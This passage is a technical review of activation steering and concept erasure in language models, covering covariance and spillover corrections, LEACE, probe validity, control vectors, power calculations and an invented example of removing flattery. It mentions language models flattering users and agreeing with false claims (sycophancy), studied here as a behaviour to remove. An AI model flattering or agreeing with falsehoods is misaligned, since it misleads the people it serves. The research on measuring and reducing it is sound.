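4. For each concept, compute the scatter, a matrix that describes how far its activations lie from the grand mean in every direction.
5. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's scatter.
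6. Find the k directions in which the result is largest (its leading eigenvectors).
7. Project the uncorrected vector onto these directions and discard the rest.

For example, suppose the uncorrected vector is (2, 1), where the first entry is the concept and the second is the topic. Suppose also that the target's examples all lie close to their average, and that the other concepts vary only in topic, with an average square of 4. With one direction kept, the topic part falls from 50% of the concept part to 27% when r is 1 and to 5% when r is 10.

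*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests the method by deliberately introducing a confound. For ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, its researchers sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single group. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well a reply expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

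| Steering vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected, natural mix | 0.565 |
| Uncorrected, 90% one topic | 0.306 |
| Known topic direction removed, 90% one topic | 0.583 |
| Contrastive Covariance Subspaces, 90% one topic | 0.543 |

The vectors support the explanation. With skewed topics, the uncorrected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, while the new method's vector had only 0.071. The method therefore recovered most of the lost performance without topic labels, though it still scored 12% lower than with the natural mix.

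The planted topic was a favorable test because topics also vary among examples of other concepts. The method can't distinguish a confound that appears only in the target's examples from the target itself. In the numerical example, if the other concepts didn't vary in topic, the method would leave the vector (2, 1) unchanged.

Most of the benefit came from adding 5 to 10 other concepts. The average score peaked at 20 and fell at 50. The researchers suggest that a large set may add noise or concepts that resemble the target.

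In the main AxBench test, the method scored 0.78 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when tuned separately for each concept. This was the best score for any steering method, but a simple instruction in the prompt scored 0.97.

### Correcting for overlapping directions

A different correction helps when researchers have steering vectors for several behaviors and want to change only one. If two vectors overlap, adding the first also moves the activation along the second. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, correct for this with the inverse of the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all the vectors.

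Suppose the vector for behavior 1 is (1, 0) and the one for behavior 2 is (0.6, 0.8). Both have a length of one, and their dot product is 0.6. Adding the first vector therefore moves the activation by 1 along the first direction and by 0.6 along the second. The Gram matrix and its inverse are:

G = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1]

G⁻¹ = [1.5625, −0.9375; −0.9375, 1.5625]

To request a change of 1 in the first behavior and 0 in the second, multiply G⁻¹ by (1, 0). The result gives the amount of each vector to add:

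1.5625 × (1, 0) − 0.9375 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, −0.75)

This combination has a dot product of 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. It is 25% longer than the original. With an overlap of 0.85, it would be 90% longer, which increases the risk of damaging the text unless the researcher lowers the contrast strength.

Pan and colleagues tested the correction on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 200 questions about climate. They steered toward one of four values at a time, such as accuracy or social justice. An AI judge compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. If the judge chose the steered replies 50% of the time, steering had not changed the emphasis on that value.

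| Steering | Steered reply emphasizes target more | Steered reply emphasizes other values more | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

The net effect is the first share minus the second. Most of its improvement comes from the drop in the second share, for the other values, to well below 50%. The corrected replies emphasized these values less than unsteered replies did, so the correction made steering more selective, but steering still affected the other values. Part of this reduced emphasis may be unavoidable when replies have limited length, because more text about one value leaves less room for the rest.

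The correction also improved the net effect of contrast-pair vectors in two larger models, but by only 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, an instruction to emphasize the target value had a net effect of 16.9%, which was not significantly different from that of corrected steering. Combining the instruction with corrected steering raised the net effect to 27.7%.

The algebra is exact only for the listed directions, so the correction doesn't protect a behavior unless a researcher adds its vector to the list. Even for listed behaviors, zero overlap doesn't guarantee zero side effects, since cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. The correction also can't improve a vector that doesn't represent its target. One type of vector for social justice still had a net effect of −5.4% after the correction.

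### Subtraction, projection and erasure

The repairs so far clean the vector, but how a researcher applies it also matters. To remove a behavior, they can subtract a fixed amount of its vector from every activation, project out each activation's component along the vector, or use least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which *LEACE* (2023) introduces. When the target is binary (present or absent), all three methods move activations parallel to the mean difference, but by different amounts.

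Suppose an activation has two entries. Sycophancy raises the first entry by 2. A formal style sets both entries 2 higher than a casual style does. The mean difference between sycophantic and plain inputs is then (2, 0), and the three operations give:

| Input | Original | Fixed subtraction | Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, formal | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Sycophantic, casual | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
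| Plain, formal | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Plain, casual | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Fixed subtraction gives the sycophantic inputs exactly the values their plain counterparts originally had. But it overshoots on the plain inputs, which had no sycophancy to remove. The plain casual input ends up at −3 in the first entry, outside the original range of −1 to 3. The two groups are also still 2 apart, so a probe can distinguish them as easily as before.

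In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) also criticize constant vectors for ignoring differences between inputs. Their method multiplies selected entries of the activation by a factor, so the size of the change depends on each entry's current value. An entry of zero doesn't change, which helps only if zero means the target is absent.

Projection removes each input's entire component along the mean difference, so the first entry becomes zero for every input. This makes the sycophantic and plain inputs identical, but it also removes the information about style in the first entry.

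LEACE removes the difference between the groups with the smallest average squared change that a linear formula can achieve. For a target that is either present or absent, the formula is:

new x = x − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(x − m)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d]

d is the mean difference, m is the average of all activations, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. In the example, the fraction equals (first entry − second entry − 1) / 2. The second entry shows how much of the first comes from style, and LEACE leaves that part unchanged. LEACE's average squared change is 1, compared with 3 for projection and 4 for fixed subtraction. Projecting to the first entry's average of 1 instead of zero would still give an average squared change of 2.

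LEACE gives all inputs an average level of sycophancy rather than making them all plain, so the plain inputs move toward the sycophantic ones. In this example, subtracting another (1, 0) from every result would give all four inputs the original plain values and keep the two groups identical.

LEACE relies on the fact that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so groups with the same average activation get the same average score. For the usual convex losses, variation around those average scores can only increase the expected loss.

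*LEACE* compares this approach with earlier ones by removing information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun. In one layer of a BERT model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative Nullspace Projection removed 360, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

A second test erased part-of-speech information at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte without erasure and after removing random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with a method that doesn't adjust for correlations between entries. A researcher who used only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

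### When the target is correlated with something useful

Erasure does more harm when the target tends to occur with something worth keeping. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using vectors that image models computed from chest X-rays. A hospital might share such vectors to help others detect collapsed lungs, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube, a common treatment. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, but only 11% of those without one did.

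Suppose a score for collapsed lungs averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. LEACE makes these two averages equal, which requires either making the score useless or making it depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Both problems appeared in the experiment. LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731 and made the condition harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without one. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

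He and colleagues therefore equalized the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, which leaves the link between tube and diagnosis in place. The probe for collapsed lungs then reached 0.865, while the attacker did about as well as before, at 0.767. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, their method's advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

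A simpler repair made the leak worse. It subtracts the overall difference between images with and without a tube from the images with one. Most of that difference comes from collapsed lungs, so the subtraction adds a new signal that identifies the treated patients. When a neural network attacker was given the diagnosis, this repair raised its AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unmodified vectors.

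If the tube and the diagnosis always occurred together, no formula could separate them. The actual data did include images of a tube without a collapsed lung, but the separate erasure had only about 100 of them to learn from.

LEACE and its variant also leave nonlinear traces. Suppose an erased value is −1 or 1 for sycophantic inputs and 0 for plain ones. Both groups average 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the value separates them. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use such a trace.

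These traces were large for the facial attributes. After LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. On new images, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

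## How to test that only the intended factor was removed

If a model flatters less after a researcher subtracts a flattery vector, the vector may have removed flattery. But the drop could also come from general damage, a lower probability for a few words, or a less friendly manner overall. Each step in this sequence tests one rival explanation:

| Step | Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random directions and shuffled labels | Any disturbance would do |
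| 2 | A constant bias or an instruction in the prompt | The effect needs no contrast |
| 3 | New answer formats, and tasks the model already does well | The vector changes format, not behavior |
| 4 | Many other behaviors | The vector changes more than the target |
| 5 | New probes and new ways to provoke the behavior | Some of the target remains |

The researcher should fix the layer and strength before step 1, because results on tuning data tend to look too good. Raj chose strengths meant to lower scores on three standard tests by at most 1 percentage point. On new questions, 23 of the 24 interventions still changed their target, but only 9 stayed within the limit, partly because the whole margin of error had to fall within it.

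### Random directions and shuffled labels

Almost any large vector changes a model's output. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several vectors meant to improve pneumonia detection changed the scores about as much as 20 random vectors did.

A fair control vector disturbs the model as much as the real vector does, but giving the two vectors equal length doesn't guarantee this. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by a set amount. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the anti-sycophancy vector moved the gap between two answers' logits by 4.23. Random vectors moved it by 1.12 on average, and none of the 320 matched the real vector's effect.

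Shuffling the labels is a harder test. The researcher reverses the subtraction in randomly chosen pairs and averages as usual. This keeps the texts and the procedure the same but should break the link to the target. Four of 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one.

Shuffling can leave much of the real vector intact, so this result doesn't prove that the real vector is meaningless. Suppose four pairs each have the difference (1, 0), and shuffling happens to reverse one of them. The average is (0.5, 0), and scaling it to full strength restores the original vector. A quarter of Luo and colleagues' shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real vector, and the four that beat the real vector were all above 0.80. Researchers who use this control should report these similarities.

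A vector can outperform random vectors without being the only one that works. Vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect.

The number of control vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of B control vectors matches the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 20 controls, the p-value can't fall below 0.048. Luo and colleagues used three kinds of control and a 1% threshold, so they needed at least 299 of each.

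A researcher testing a probe should retrain it on every shuffled set and account for the uncertainty in any correction. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026; not the Braun who studied steering vectors) used probes to check whether models had seen test questions during training. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once the calculation included the variance of a correction for surface differences between texts.

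### Simpler substitutes, new formats and mastered tasks

A contrast is unnecessary if a constant works as well, as it did for some hallucination methods. A prompt is the other substitute to try. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users' false claims 93% of the time with a casual prompt, but only 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% with one that addressed it as an expert. A steering vector built from the casual prompts captured agreement in general. With the neutral prompt, it reduced agreement with correct claims about hard facts by 30%.

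Step 3 keeps the vector fixed and changes the answer letters, the answer words or the task. Changes like these showed that the steering vectors described earlier were biased toward particular letters and labels. For sycophancy, a useful test pairs each user who is wrong with one who is right. A vector that corrects facts should improve answers to the users who are wrong without changing answers to those who are right, whereas a vector for contradicting people will make answers to the users who are right worse.

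Luo and colleagues ran this test on 64 facts, with two models and two ways of scoring fixed answers. Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. The only combination that passed was Qwen with one of the scoring methods.

The result reversed when the models gave open-ended replies. According to human raters, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong and 3 points more often to users who were right. Qwen improved by less than 2 points with users who were wrong. Nearly all the replies reached a 64-token limit, so this isn't a full test of conversation, but it shows that passing a test with fixed answers may not carry over to open-ended replies.

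Raj found a related failure with a hallucination vector. Adding the vector and subtracting it each raised hallucination in open-ended replies from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. The increase in both directions suggests general damage to the model.

### Why accuracy is a poor way to choose a probe

Researchers often choose a probe by its accuracy and treat its direction as the target, which is risky because an accurate probe can also respond to an irrelevant feature (Klein, 2026, *Decodability Is Not Validity*). Let T be 1 when the target is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for an irrelevant feature. One probe gives the score T and another gives T + 0.5N. The second probe gives every positive case at least 1 and every negative case at most 0.5, so it has a perfect AUROC like the first, even though its score also changes with N.

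Klein measured this sensitivity in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. The training sets had correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 between the target and the irrelevant feature. At 0.9, the irrelevant feature appears in 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, while at 0.5 it is equally common in both.

The test then edits only the irrelevant feature. For example, one edit changes a restaurant review's opinion of the food but not of the service, and another changes the gendered words in a surgeon's biography. Two AI judges had to approve each edit. Placebo edits replace neutral words with synonyms, so they change neither feature.

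Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after an edit, divided by the gap between the scores of positive and negative examples. A value of 1 means that changing the irrelevant feature moves the score as far as changing the target would. The table gives the range for Qwen probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

| Target | Irrelevant feature | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
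|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Within ±0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review | Negation | Within ±0.08 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Negative product review | First person | Within ±0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

The median change after placebo edits was only 0.01 to 0.06, so editing itself doesn't explain the larger values. Training correlation explains most of them. In ordinary reviews, first-person words are unrelated to sentiment, while negation is more common in negative reviews. Yet when both had a training correlation of 0.9, the probes relied more on first-person words.

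AUROC didn't reliably show which probes were sensitive to an unintended factor. At a correlation of 0.9, 65 Qwen probes for occupation were statistically equivalent to the best one, but their sensitivity to gender ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. Across all settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38. Editing the target didn't identify the good probes either, because all the near-best service probes responded fully to changes in the opinion of the service.

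A better rule is to choose the probe that works best on cases that break the usual correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses. For occupation in Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by 0.001. When Klein also allowed probes with the gender direction projected out, sensitivity fell to 0.03. For restaurant reviews, the same steps lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and then to 0.34, so about half of it remained.

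Balanced training also has a limit. At a correlation of 0.5, food edits moved the service score by a median of only 0.07 on average, because opposite shifts in individual reviews partly canceled. When Klein ignored the sign of each shift, the median was 0.25.

The edits are the weakest part of the study. Two further AI readers judged 12% to 22% of the approved negation edits faulty, although the ranking of the probes stayed nearly the same whichever judges had to approve an edit. Klein also measures only what a probe responds to in the text, not the effect of subtracting its direction from a running model.

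### Measuring the target and everything else

A test of selectivity needs to measure both how much the intervention changes the target and how well it leaves other behavior unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) measures both by copying part of a model's activations from one run into another. Suppose a researcher thinks a direction encodes a city's continent. They take its value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" and insert it while the model completes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia". With the same insertion, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

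The Cause score is the share of target answers that change as intended, and the Iso score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The overall score is their average. An intervention that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, which averages to 0.5, so the two scores should always appear separately.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a harmonic mean instead, which gives an intervention that does nothing a score of 0. They call the two parts completeness and selectivity, and measure them with new probes trained on separate data. For removing a property with two possible values:

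completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's probabilities for another property) / (largest possible change)

Here p is the probability the new probe assigns to one value after the removal. If p is 0.7, completeness is 0.6. If the probability for another property falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the largest possible change was 0.9, so selectivity is 0.89. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is 0.72.

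They tested interventions on a BERT model's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The intervention should not affect the number of another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". These are final-layer results at each method's most reliable setting:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Nullspace Projection | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
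| AlterRep | Replaces it with the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces it with the opposite value, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method scored high on both measures in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trade-off also appears in image generators. When *RASteer* (2026) increased the strength of its style removal from 1.5 to 4, recognition of the styles that were supposed to remain fell from 99.0% to 93.3%.

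Probes alone can make an intervention look more selective than it is. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) labeled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then searched two small language models for features that predicted only one of the four. Most features did predict only one, but steering a single feature often changed several concepts. A test of what an intervention leaves intact therefore also has to measure the model's behavior afterward.

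Step 4 needs a broad panel of behaviors, such as the 67 in the cross-effect matrix. A search can add behaviors that nobody thought to include. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. They give the original and changed models the same prompts and have another model describe a difference between the replies. A separate model then tries to use this description to tell new replies apart without knowing their source. When they secretly gave a model one of 36 personas, in every run at least one description identified the persona, even though none of the prompts concerned that persona's topic.

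### When removal takes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the target alone would classify every case correctly. Common training methods favor a wide margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest cases. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the unwanted concept and the second represents something useful:

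| Case | Activation | Distance using only the first entry | Distance using both entries equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Concept present | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Concept absent | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Concept absent | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes are perfectly accurate, but the second has the wider margin, so training favors it. Projecting out its direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which destroys the useful feature. It also turns (3, −1) into (2, −2), which leaves part of the concept behind and mixes it into the useful entry.

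Kumar and colleagues tested whether removing a concept damages other features. They trained classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, then applied Iterative Nullspace Projection, which should have left the predictions unchanged. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance whenever the task and the concept were correlated. Stopping the removal early can also make a classifier rely more on the concept. In an artificial task with a correlation of 0.8, they stopped when accuracy began to drop. Changing the concept then moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

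Canby and colleagues reply that these problems are most serious for removal and need not apply to replacement. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as Iterative Nullspace Projection but had much higher reliability. They acknowledge that part of this gap may come from the measurement. Removal is meant to leave the subject neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence does, so the new probes are applied to activations unlike any in their training data.

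Other replies change the removal method. *LEACE* needs no trained probe. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the activations to keep their covariance with a useful label, which is impossible if the useful and unwanted directions coincide. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) targets nonlinear traces and checks for them with classifiers trained after the removal.

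*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) shows that knowledge can also remain in the vectors a model assigns to its input tokens, which most erasure methods don't target, and that this makes the knowledge easier to relearn. Step 5 should therefore include new linear and nonlinear probes at several layers, and new prompts designed to elicit the behavior.

### The smallest detectable effect

A test may find no side effect because it is too small to detect one. *MedHELM* (2025) gives the usual formula for two runs on the same questions:

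smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / √(number of questions)

The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. For answers scored as right or wrong, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) replaces the standard deviation with the square root of d, where d is the share of questions that only one of the two runs answers correctly.

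Suppose steering changes whether the answer is right on 10% of 400 math questions. The smallest change in accuracy that the test can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(0.1/400) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. A true loss of 2 points would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it with the same reliability would take about 1,960 questions.

The same formula helps explain why most individual losses in Raj's math tests were not statistically clear. With 64 problems per test and a d of 20%, the smallest detectable effect is about 16 points, well above the average loss of 10 points.

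Correcting for many comparisons makes side effects harder to detect. In a 100-item example from *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), the correction raised the smallest detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. With 20 behaviors, dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20 raises the smallest detectable effect from the 4.4 points above to 6.1.

Using the same questions before and after steering reduces noise. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), this typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half. Sampling several answers per question also reduces noise. In a worked example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

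To claim that a side effect is negligible, the researcher should set a tolerance in advance and show that the effect's whole confidence interval lies within it. A nonsignificant result alone isn't enough.

### A worked example: removing flattery

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants a chatbot to stop flattering users about their essays. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes exaggerated praise from agreement with false claims, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can do either without the other. The developer therefore targets exaggerated praise and includes agreement with false claims in the panel of other behaviors.

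The developer builds a vector from 300 pairs of flattering and plain replies to weak essays, then fixes the layer and strength. On 400 new weak essays, subtracting the vector lowers the share of flattering replies from 62% to 14%.

| Step | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | With 299 random vectors, flattery stays between 55% and 66%. With 299 shuffled-label vectors, the lowest result is 17%. | Pass |
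| 2. Substitutes | Lowering the logits of words such as "amazing" gives 45%. An instruction not to flatter gives 20%. | Pass against the word bias, close to a tie with the prompt |
| 3. Formats and mastered tasks | Flattery also falls in German and in replies that give only a mark. But deserved praise for excellent essays falls from 91% to 48%. | Fail |

The vector fails step 3 because every training pair used a weak essay, so flattery and praise always occurred together. The developer adds pairs in which both replies give an excellent essay the praise it deserves, but only one exaggerates. The new vector has to start again from step 1:

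| Step | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Controls and substitutes | Flattery falls to 18%. No control vector does as well, and the prompt still gives 20%. | Pass, but no clear advantage over the prompt |
| 3. Formats and mastered tasks | The effect holds in every format. Deserved praise falls only from 91% to 90%. | Pass, with a tolerance of 5 points |
| 4a. Math, 400 questions | Accuracy changes by −1 point, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. | Inconclusive, with a tolerance of 2 points |
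| 4b. Math, 2,000 questions | Accuracy changes by −0.4 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 1.0. | Pass |
| 4c. Other behaviors | Harsh remarks rise from 4% to 13%. With the prompt, they rise to 6%. | Fail |
| 5. What remains | A new probe still separates flattering from plain replies, with an AUROC of 0.93. When users beg for encouragement, the model flatters them 38% of the time. | Fail |

The probe result in step 5 is unsurprising, because a fixed subtraction moves flattering and plain replies by the same amount. The replies to users who beg for encouragement matter more, because they show that the behavior remains. The developer can say that the vector reduces flattery, but not that it isolates or removes flattery. The prompt reduces flattery about as much and causes fewer harsh remarks, so it is the better choice unless it does worse in the tests the developer has run only on the vector.

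### Behaviors that nobody measured

No panel of test behaviors can show that an intervention has no other effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports that one of the most selective vectors in its smaller Gemma model changed 9 of the 66 other behaviors. A panel of 10 behaviors drawn at random from those 66 would miss all 9 about 20% of the time, even with perfect measurements. The vector may also have changed behaviors that the researchers didn't think to include in the 66.

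Automated searches like that of Pope and colleagues widen the panel, but they can find only differences that appear in replies to the chosen prompts. Even on those prompts, rare behaviors are hard to rule out. If a steered model never gives dangerous medical advice in 1,000 test conversations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to conversations like those tested.
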